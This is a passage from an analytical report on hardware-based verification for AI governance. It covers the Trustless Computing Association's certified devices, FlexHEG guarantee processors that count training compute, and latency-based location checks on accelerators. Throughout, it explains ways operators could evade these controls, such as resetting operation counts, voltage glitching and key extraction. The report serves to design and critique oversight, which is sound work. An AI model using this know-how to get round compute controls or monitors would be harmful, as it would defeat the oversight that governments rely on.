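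Officials need better devices than they have. When US officials and executives travelled to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, they had to leave their personal devices behind, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Team Hit With 'Digital Blackout' During Tense China Showdown*. This is evidence of the problem, but it is not evidence that the same officials would carry a device certified by an international body.

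Seevik Controls is a small computer for the functions that keep AI and other critical systems under control. The association lists access control, security monitoring, firmware updates, compliance systems and "AI value systems", a term it does not define. In the imagined data centre, such computers could hold the update-signing key, store the activity logs and control access to the key store.

Until March 2023, the association planned to sell Seevik Net first and use the demand for it to develop Seevik Controls. It reversed the order because states had been reluctant to face how exposed their communications were, which the association calls an "ostrich effect", and because rapid progress in AI had increased demand for controls that several countries could trust. Market conditions prompted the change, not engineering progress on the controls. The association acknowledges that its plan still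 focuses mostly on Seevik Net.

The two products also face different opponents, because a phone's owner wants it to be secure, while the operator of an inspected data centre may want to defeat the control computer. The association's rules let users reprogram a device once its tamper detection has warned everybody else, which suits a phone. On a control computer, the same rule would let the operator switch off the safeguard and leave the inspectors with only a warning.

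The new organisation would both certify these products and help to build and exploit them. Sweden's Combitech had a similar conflict of interest when it tested and certified a gateway made by its parent company.

### Open designs, reviewers and witnesses

The Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* lists the requirements, which apply in full to "critical" components, meaning those whose flaws the rest of the system cannot contain. Anyone must be able to inspect the design of such a component, from the processor's source files to its firmware and programming tools, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Makers must also remove features and give up performance so that reviewers have less to read. The association has looked mainly at designs derived from the seL4 kernel and from RISC-V, an open processor standard, which are reasonable choices.

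The requirements assume a stronger attacker than an ordinary Common Criteria evaluation does. This attacker spends tens of millions of dollars to compromise the supply chain in the short version and hundreds of millions in the full version. Both budgets fall between the $10 million of RAND's OC4 operations and the $1 billion of OC5.

Many experts would review each component, with "very strong incentives, including ethical" to report any flaw only to the certification body. The association does not say what it would pay them. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys unpublished flaws, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. A flaw in a device that ministers carry might fetch a similar price, so the body would have to rely heavily on the reviewers' ethics. The body would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which would make it a target.

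Participating states would make a similar promise. The Trustless Computing Association's *From Crypto AG to cyber democracy, liberty and peace* proposes that they tell the body, and only the body, about any flaws they find in certified systems. In return, the body would consider their requests to read suspects' data. Nobody could check whether an intelligence agency had kept its most valuable discovery to itself, and an agency that did so would still benefit from the arrangement.

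The association would make chips by renting time in an existing European factory with older technology, since building a plant costs between €200 million and €4 billion. Five trained citizen witnesses, drawn at random, would join the technicians in watching six to eight critical phases of production, with extra sensors on the equipment. The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Fab* justifies this with a 2005 warning from the US Defense Science Board that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication".

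Inspection has improved since 2005, and the German team that compared chips with their design files missed changes only in its densest chip. With an older manufacturing process, inspectors could image a sample afterwards, so the witnesses would not have to catch everything, though dopant changes would still be hard to see. By the association's own count, however, a small foundry has more than 1,000 staff and at least 800 separate processes, and in dozens of them nobody could detect a malicious change later. Witnesses at six to eight phases would miss most of those processes.

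The foundry plan also weakens the claim to neutrality. Critics might object that criminals or hostile states could copy the open designs. The association replies that it may keep some hardware designs unpublished if its safeguards prove too weak, and that intelligence services could easily insert vulnerabilities into the copies during design or fabrication. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what would stop the same services from tampering with the certified chips.

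### Splitting a key among three countries

Seevik Net would store users' sensitive data and copies of their keys in special hosting rooms in at least three countries. It would split each key using secret sharing, which relies on very simple arithmetic, so that no room would hold a whole key.

Suppose the key is the single digit 7 and the rooms are in Switzerland, Italy and Brazil. The provider picks two random digits, 4 for Switzerland and 9 for Italy. Brazil gets 4, the digit that makes the total end in 7 (4 + 9 + 4 = 17). A thief who breaks into the Swiss and Italian rooms gets the 4 and the 9, but Brazil's digit could be anything from 0 to 9. The key could be too, and no amount of computing power would narrow it down. A real key has about 78 digits, and the provider could split each one the same way.

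This version has a practical weakness, since a fire in one room destroys the key for good. A different method lets any two rooms recover it. Imagine a clock face numbered from 0 to 10, so that counting on from 10 leads back to 0. The provider picks a random step, say 3, and moves round the clock from the key:

- Switzerland gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Italy gets the number one step further on, which is 2.
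- Brazil gets the number after another step, which is 5.

If Switzerland and Italy cooperate, they can work out that the step from 10 round to 2 is 3, then go back 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. Italy and Brazil, or Switzerland and Brazil, can find it in a similar way. One room alone learns nothing about the key, because if it doesn't know the step, its number could have come from any key.

The association's requirements do not make clear which method it would use. According to one clause, an attacker who succeeds in one country has only a third of the required keys and must also succeed in the other two, which describes the first method. Another clause lets jurors in a room under attack destroy everything in it, on the grounds that the keys and data remain available in the other rooms. That works only if the other rooms can recover the key without anything from the destroyed room.

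The choice matters because two of the rooms could be in NATO countries. According to a summary in the requirements, the three nations will come from different military or intelligence alliances, but the detailed rules require only that one be outside the others' alliance. If any two rooms can rebuild a key, two allied governments could read a Brazilian diplomat's messages without Brazil's room. A rival state should insist either that all three rooms take part or that no two are in allied countries.

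The machine that combines the pieces of the key briefly holds the whole key, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. The requirements allow threshold cryptography instead, in which each room does part of the decryption and nobody ever assembles the key.

### What five citizens can detect

Nobody could administer a hosting room remotely. To enter one for any reason, staff would need the presence and approval of at least five randomly chosen local citizens, plus a lawyer and two system administrators. These citizens could record everything and ask for a copy of all the code before and after the visit. Ten or more other citizens could watch by video and would also have to approve. The rooms would have glass fronts on busy streets. Guerreschi's earlier organisation set up a version of such a room in the centre of Rome in 2007.

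Random selection makes bribery difficult. If one citizen in ten would take a bribe, and the five jurors choose independently, the chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. Random selection is less effective against threats, because a government that can frighten one local citizen can usually frighten five. The rooms in other countries protect against that.

An honest juror also has to notice that something is wrong.

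| Event | Would five honest citizens notice? |
|---|---|
| An administrator tries to enter alone | Yes, because the lock needs their approval |
| A court order names a different person from the one whose data the staff request | Yes, with the lawyer's help |
| A court order is a good forgery | Only if they contact the court |
| A technician plugs in an extra device | Probably, if they have a list of the permitted equipment |
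| The server runs a different program from the published one | Only if they can read its storage with equipment of their own |
| The published program contains a hidden flaw | No |
| The random number generator produces guessable keys | No |
| A factory worker brings in an unlisted wafer or mask | Possibly, if it happens during a phase they watch |
| A factory machine applies slightly different dopants | No |

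The copy of the code offers weaker protection than it seems. If the server itself produces the copy, a compromised server can supply a clean version while running different code.

Juries would have helped in the recent Salt Typhoon case, in which hackers remotely took over a telecoms administrator's account. A room that accepts no remote commands would have stopped that. Jurors would not have caught the intruder's change to Juniper's source code, because the official release contained the change and every comparison with it would have matched. Expert review has to find flaws of this kind, and the jury then makes sure that the staff install and use the reviewed product as they promised.

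The association has said that the body could process urgent requests from investigators within one or two hours. A request that needs two rooms would require ten jurors, two lawyers and four administrators in two countries to be ready at short notice. The jurors would probably come from a standing pool, which would give an attacker more time to identify and approach its members.

### The dispute over lawful access

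The hosting rooms hold copies of keys so that users can recover lost data and so that authorities with legal permission can read protected communications, which is known as lawful access. For a request from the room's own country, the jury and the lawyer would check that the court order is valid and not plainly unconstitutional. For a request from abroad, a board of 15 eminent jurists would tell the jury what to release. A technical limit would cap how many users' data anyone could extract in a given period.

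Governments have pressed for such access for decades. In October 2020 the United States, Britain, India, Japan and others issued a joint statement on encryption and public safety. The Trustless Computing Association replied in *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020) that privacy and access are a "both or neither" challenge. It argues that powerful states will not give up the ability to read the messages of criminals and adversaries, and that without official access they secretly weaken standards and products, which exposes everybody. It concludes that a truly secure device can survive only if it offers supervised access, and that the device's safeguards can protect that access too. Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018), in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, concede that access adds an "inevitable" risk, but they expect the total risk to be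 lower than with any other secure system.

The association cites the CIA's secret access to Crypto AG's machines as evidence that access can be restricted to the intended parties. But Swiss intelligence exploited the same weak ciphers without being a party to the scheme, so the example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Neumann, Landau and colleagues, presents the cryptographers' case against government access. The group consisted of 15 computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied the same question in 1997. Modern messaging apps use a fresh key for each message and then delete it, so someone who steals a phone cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. An access system has to keep those keys or an equivalent, which creates a store of keys that attackers will try hard to reach. It also adds complexity, which leads to security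 flaws. Finally, a service with users in many countries has to decide which governments may request access.

The association has a fair answer to the last two points. Splitting keys among three countries is much safer than keeping them in one vault, and the board of jurists is at least a definite procedure for foreign requests. The association deals less well with the risk to old messages. It would keep only "time-limited" keys, which limits the loss, but a thief who obtained them could read everything from the period they cover. Its rooms, locks, video links and recovery software also add to what has to work correctly.

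Schneier (2019) points out in *Attorney General William Barr on Encryption Policy* that a weakness in consumer devices also affects lawmakers and nuclear plant operators, because they use the same phones as everyone else. He was answering the US attorney general's remark that the debate was about consumer products and not nuclear launch codes. Supporters of access sometimes try to limit it to ordinary consumers, but Seevik Net would build it into a device designed for ministers and diplomats. A foreign minister would have to accept that 15 jurists from other countries could approve the release of their messages.

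The disagreement is partly about what governments will allow. Both sides could agree that a sound device with no built-in means of access is safer than the same device with one, but the proposers think governments will not allow devices without one. Signal is evidence against this view. It is popular and offers no such access, yet it remains legal in most democracies, and US officials have recommended it. However, French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, in 2020, which fits the prediction that states will hack systems that give them no access.

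In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to make its customers' encrypted cloud backups readable on request. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. US officials objected to the order and said in August that Britain had dropped it, but in October newspapers reported a narrower order for British users only. The proposers can cite this as a case of a democratic government refusing to tolerate a system it could not read. Opponents can reply that the pressure left British customers with less protection, and that even a close ally refused to accept one state's access to data worldwide.

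The European Commission published a plan for police access to data in June 2025, with a technology roadmap on encryption to follow in 2026. In Switzerland, proposed surveillance rules led Proton, an encrypted e-mail company, to begin moving equipment abroad in 2025. The Swiss proposal is a problem for the association, which launched in Geneva, because its requirements exclude any country where interception laws would bind the service. Opponents of police access also cite the Salt Typhoon intrusions. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that these intrusions may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, and that in December 2025 the US government paused plans to sanction China over them.

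The association attaches lawful access to both Seevik Net and Seevik Controls, but the case for it is much weaker for Seevik Controls. Someone who recovers an update-signing key can tamper with every accelerator on the site, while a message key only lets them read someone's messages. Treaty inspectors could receive their evidence directly, so a control computer probably doesn't need lawful access.

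### Who could join, and who has shown interest

The association calls the United States, China and Israel the "cyber superpowers" and invites all three to apply. To keep the organisation neutral, it would suspend each application until all three had applied. The rule would stop any of them from shaping the body before the other two joined. It would also let any of them keep the other two out by not applying, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, might have to wait for Israel. The rule does not cover other states with strong intelligence services, so Germany could join at once, although its intelligence service half-owned Crypto AG.

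Founding states would contribute about CHF 2 million each on average, and others could take part in governance for a smaller yearly fee. Ten founders would provide CHF 20 million, a tenth or less of the attacker budget assumed in the requirements.

The Trustless Computing Association reports interest from states, but attending a meeting or joining a funding application does not commit a state to anything. In October 2024 it counted nine states and three intergovernmental organisations "interested to join". Elsewhere it refers to more than 15 states, but that figure includes those that had only taken part in its events. Its *Traction with nation states* describes very extensive contacts with Germany and Italy, and substantial interest from the UN's computing centre in developing the system. Most of the details are confidential, including the names of the states that took part in its 2023 workshops.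 The most specific claim of official support is that the Austrian and Italian certification bodies for secret government IT joined its applications for EU research money in 2015 and 2016.

There is little evidence from outside the association. Digital Watch's *Building the trustless computing certification body* (2019) reports on a panel at a UN forum in Geneva, where several experts agreed that better certification was necessary but would be hard to achieve. Guerreschi moderated the panel, and no government official spoke. The ITU's record of the 2023 talk reproduces the association's own text. These records confirm that the project existed and was presented publicly, but not that any state had agreed to join or pay.

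### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

In July 2024 the association convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the US proposal of 1946 to put nuclear weapons and materials under international control. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* called it the new primary vehicle for the association's work on AI. The plan at first included the certification body under the name "IT Security Agency". Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal from around the end of 2024, proposed it alongside an AI safety agency and a global public AI laboratory. The appeal raised no money on the platform where it was posted.

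The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI originally had a neutrality rule that kept the superpowers waiting while smaller states built the institution. It now begins with the superpowers, and is trying to persuade about a dozen people close to President Trump to support an AI treaty led by the United States and China. In its 2026 funding updates, the Coalition reports a 356-page strategy memo, contacts with staff at the leading AI companies, and a September round table in Washington that it turned into private consultations. It spends about $7,500 a month.

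Neither these updates nor Guerreschi's own 2026 description of the campaign mentions the certification body, Seevik Net or Seevik Controls. *The ASI Race* (2026), the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's draft programme for a symposium in Rome, covers diplomacy, religion and the design of a treaty process but has no session on secure hardware. The memo has 13 pages on enforcement, where a successor to the certification body would most naturally appear. Guerreschi still leads the work, which still aims for an international agreement with reliable enforcement, but the Coalition's public appeals no longer mention the device, the juries or the hosting rooms.

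## Trusted processors and location checks on AI chips

The Trustless Computing Association planned to certify a small control computer separate from the AI hardware. Other researchers would put the trusted part on the accelerator's own circuit board, where an operator would find it harder to route work around it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) describes the most detailed plan of this kind, known as FlexHEG. Dalrymple devised the original concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study. Nobody appears to have built the full system. A simpler related system, which mainly checks a chip's location, already covers more than 100,000 Nvidia accelerators.

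### The guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is a small security chip that sits between an accelerator and the rest of the data centre. It shares a secure enclosure with the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. Instructions and results pass through it, so it can read them, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, and sign statements about the computation. Guarantee processors on many accelerators can pool their records. Inspectors could then receive one signed statement that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations to train, without learning the exact number or anything about the model's design.

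If someone breaks into the enclosure, its sensors wipe the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses in the accelerator, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could destroy accelerators by remote command.

States could have the system only report on the work, or also enforce rules. If it only reports, the operator can run anything, and other governments respond when the operator breaks a rule or stops sending reports. The casing then only has to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later. If the system enforces rules, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work. An operator who no longer minds being caught could cut that processor off, so this version needs a casing that disables the accelerator before the attacker reaches the chips. Neither version can detect the purpose of a computation.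 For example, a model that searches a program for security flaws does the same work whether a defender or an attacker is using it.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare several places for the guarantee processor in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. For a design that outsiders could build without the accelerator's maker, they prefer the network interface controller, the part that connects an accelerator to other servers. A large training run has to exchange data between servers, and that data passes through the controller. Some data-centre companies already fit their own controllers, as Amazon does in systems that use Nvidia accelerators. The controller can also read an accelerator's memory directly. In 2025, however, Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked other companies' devices from doing this, so the design might require Nvidia to change that mode.

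The guarantee processor must also check that the accelerator did what the operator declared. It could repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing blocks. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of them, which could recheck roughly half a percent of the work. An operator who misdescribed one part of the work would probably go undetected, but the chance of going undetected would fall to about 0.5 percent if the operator misdescribed 1,000 parts.

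### One rule, from agreement to enforcement

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may put more than 10^26 arithmetic operations into training a model unless both approve. If each of the 20,000 accelerators at the imagined data centre performs 10^15 operations a second, the site would reach the limit in 58 days. The rule would take effect as follows:

1. Engineers from both governments write the counting rule as software for the guarantee processor. Each government compiles the code itself and checks that the hashes match.
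2. Each government signs the hash with its private key. The factory installed the matching public keys in every guarantee processor during assembly. (In a larger agreement, a set number of states would have to sign.)
3. The operator loads the update, from a disk if the site has no outside connection. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and rejects any version older than the one it already runs.
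4. The guarantee processor also needs a signed licence, which lasts perhaps three months and names the oldest software version that it permits. If the operator skips the update, the accelerator stops when the current licence runs out.
5. During training, each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations. Before it sends results to another accelerator, it sends its list of counts. The receiver adds any entries that it lacks and keeps the higher number for the rest.
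6. When the entries add up to 10^26, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator. In a system that only reports, it would refuse to sign a statement of compliance.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list for the whole site would be about half a megabyte.

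An operator could try to hide work by stopping a run just below the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it into a new run whose operation count starts from zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore restrict data from outside the system. Before a large file could be loaded, either an auditor would have to confirm its origin, or several months would have to pass after an auditor or a public blockchain first recorded its hash. With a three-month wait, an operator who wanted 10^27 operations would have to chain ten runs and spend more than two years waiting.

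At this site, a three-month licence would give the operator enough time to complete a 58-day run after the governments have signed a rule against it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest software versions might last only a month, so that users would install corrections quickly. A one-month limit would also stop the forbidden run about halfway.

Operation counts are an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A developer can improve a model with little computation by training it on a stronger model's answers, one of several loopholes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists. The governments could respond with a new rule and another signed update, which is why the proposal is called flexible.

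The process assumes that the guarantee processor runs only signed software. An attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a signature, causing the check to pass by mistake. Designers can make the chip repeat the check, but the enclosure still has to keep such attackers out.

### Three routes to a design that rivals would accept

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard that is based on existing technology and is better than nothing. They consider three routes to the permanent design.

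| Route | What the states would do | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinise an existing design | Review a design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra and correct its faults | Probably the quickest and cheapest | A subtle weakness may predate the review, and commercial designs assume weaker attackers |
| Design a new one together | Agree on the attackers to resist and justify every choice to one another | Each state sees why the others want each feature | Slow, and it requires rivals to cooperate closely |
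| Combine parts from each bloc | Each bloc makes its own version of the same part, and the device uses both | Neither bloc has to trust the other's part | Higher cost, and the parts may disagree |

On the third route, everything would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. The security parts might then add 10 percent, rather than 5 percent, to the cost of an accelerator.

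The two processors would have to share any random numbers they use for encryption, because otherwise two honest chips would produce different outputs and lock the device. Either bloc could also stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would prevent that, but then any two makers could outvote the third. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure around whatever compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest several nested enclosures from different blocs.

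Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since the builder would want a casing that the other bloc could not open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built a hidden flaw into the licence check could use it to restrict the other's chips.

It seems most practical to use an existing open project for the guarantee processor's software and logical design, and to design a new enclosure jointly. In 2025 only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM product. The makers disclose too little about how their casings work to satisfy a rival state, and a casing for an accelerator would have to let out much more heat than one for a device that only stores keys.

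### Watching the factory

Once the states had a design, an international body would oversee production. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing machines so they can produce only the approved guarantee processor, unless the body's representative authorises something else. Someone other than the maker would test every chip at a laboratory chosen at random. Each bloc would keep at least one person in the factory at all times, with cameras as a backup, and the factory would screen its staff for ties to intelligence agencies.

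The body would also break open some of the sampled devices to confirm that they disable themselves. Outside researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would receive rewards for defeating the process in authorised tests. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the procedures, since the main threat comes from the participating states, which would know them anyway.

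Locked machines would cover more of the process than the Trustless Computing Association's five citizen witnesses could, but a lock on the machine that prints the circuits would not stop somebody from changing the dopants. Both blocs would also have to trust the companies that make the machines. Aarne and Petrie expect that the factory would not be the weakest link. That seems right for a state that needs thousands of altered chips, but it is less certain for a thief who needs only one, because a small random sample will almost always miss a single altered chip.

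After production, the body's register would cover FlexHEG devices, powerful chips without them, data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Inspectors would look for tampering and check that the registered owner still has each device. Operators would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could report a working accelerator as broken and move it to a secret site.

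### Cost, time and the chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and the largest part is a trustworthy guarantee processor. If the system fits existing hardware easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If not, accelerator makers would have to build it in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in FlexHEG would displace older ones from leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work. A maker who started in December 2026 would reach that point between 2030 and late 2034.

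The 2025 reports aimed for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. That date now looks out of reach. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures an accelerator's power consumption. Power readings would be hard for an operator to falsify without altering the hardware, but they give only a rough idea of the accelerator's work. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed FlexHEG as a plausible idea without a working prototype. It also noted that nobody had published how much an accelerator slows down when all its traffic passes through a second chip.

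Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes spreading thousands of tiny licence checkers through the accelerator instead of relying on a single guarantee processor. Each checker would control some essential circuitry that stops working without a fresh licence. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 percent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have far more to disable, but only newly designed chips could include the checkers. Each accelerator would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain a licence, and the operator of an isolated site might worry that the message contained secrets.

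Neither design addresses the millions of accelerators already in use. Engineers could retrofit these by replacing some network controllers, plugging in an extra card, or asking the maker to reprogram a processor already on the chip, but each option would be less secure. Aarne and Petrie propose using makers' sales records to take a census of chips, then recalling some for conversion and overseeing the rest. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because they think few large companies or states could stockpile them unnoticed. Relatively few companies own most data-centre accelerators, so the census could cover most of these chips.

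The census would miss smuggled chips because their owners have good reason not to answer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How reply time limits distance

Location checks address smuggling directly and need no enclosure or new chip. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay.

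Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys accelerators, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, receives a reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. That accelerator is then within 500 kilometres of Singapore. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would have taken at least 26 milliseconds.

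Because no reply can travel faster than light, a quick one is strong evidence that the accelerator is nearby. A slow reply may only be the result of a busy network, an indirect cable route or deliberate delay. A careful regulator would allow for a distance of 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, because radio signals travel through air about 50 percent faster than light travels through fibre.

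The method is less precise than satellite navigation. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply that reached a landmark there after 2 milliseconds would not show which side of the border the accelerator was on. Landmarks in several cities narrow the area, since the accelerator must be within range of all of them. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, satellite navigation would not work well here because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

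The check locates the accelerator's signing key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and use the accelerator in Shenzhen. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys from Intel processors but not from Nvidia's accelerators. A smuggler can also disconnect the accelerator from the internet. The regulator then has to treat the lack of a response as a reason to send an inspector.

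Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, because those accelerators are where they should be. The US Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026, partly for this reason, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

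US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The bill would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or later transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose from options including location signals, company declarations and periodic inspections, and since one option would be enough, the Act might not lead to location signals at all.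 Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections would give companies time to move incriminating items off the site before inspectors arrive. The criticism seems fair, since nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

The Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. On 3 December, the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had changed very little.

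Nvidia had meanwhile begun to track chips itself. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool judges whether accelerators are at authorised sites from server data and the delay in servers' replies (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

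Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company did not disclose penalties for refusing. The requirement will have little effect on smugglers who buy through shell companies and never register as cloud providers. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites one deal, reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

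### Are location checks untested?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, who said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

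The method has now been tested. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, refers to demonstrations on H100s, and Fleet Intelligence already measures reply times. It is less clear how well the method would work against a smuggler who owns the accelerator and can attack it in a laboratory. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the Act does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

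*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the best available way to track chips is to use signals from landmarks and follow up leads with inspections. It expected this method to help enforcement and raise smugglers' costs, but also found "significant shortcomings" that it thought had received too little attention. CSET would make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale.

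Cost estimates also differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a US think tank, estimates that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's system includes inspectors, who probably cost far more than the landmarks.

### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

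A few days later Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, published a post under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw and a target for hackers, and gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States promoted in 1993. Within about a year, a researcher found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

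This objection is good against remote off switches but weaker against location checks. A landmark needs only a signed random number and the time it arrived, so an attacker who took one over would learn where accelerators are but could not control them. A tool such as Fleet Intelligence, which also gathers data from servers, gives attackers somewhat more to attack.

Supporters of the Act reply that it rules out such dangers. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the US advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. A chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could require it.

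China would have reason for concern even without the Act, because Nvidia signs the firmware for its accelerators. A US government that could compel the company could already have it send an update that tracks or disables them, with or without a location check. CSET recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the US agency that enforces export controls, run the landmarks. This would reduce Nvidia's conflict of interest, since Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking, but it would give a Chinese buyer no more reason to trust the arrangement.

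A guarantee processor that both states had examined might reassure China more than Nvidia's denial can. If all traffic to the accelerator had to pass through this processor, it could reject any firmware update that China had not also signed. The United States would then have to let China block updates to American-designed accelerators, including urgent security repairs.

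## Verification without a chip that both sides trust

A guarantee processor would help two rival states only if both believed it had no hidden functions. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build a much simpler device that both host and inspector could trust, and no treaty has used one. Some AI researchers have concluded that each state should rely only on its own chips and that the two should share only simple parts, such as glass fibres.

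### Thirty years of warhead verification

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly. A treaty that limited warheads would need a way to confirm that an object presented for dismantling is a real warhead. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can pick up from a few metres away, but the full readings would also reveal how the weapon is built.

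An information barrier is a device that takes the readings, analyses them internally and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device cannot leak anything else, while the inspector must be sure that a "pass" comes from a real measurement and not from a hidden switch. Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication, so "certification" has a narrower meaning here than in the Common Criteria.

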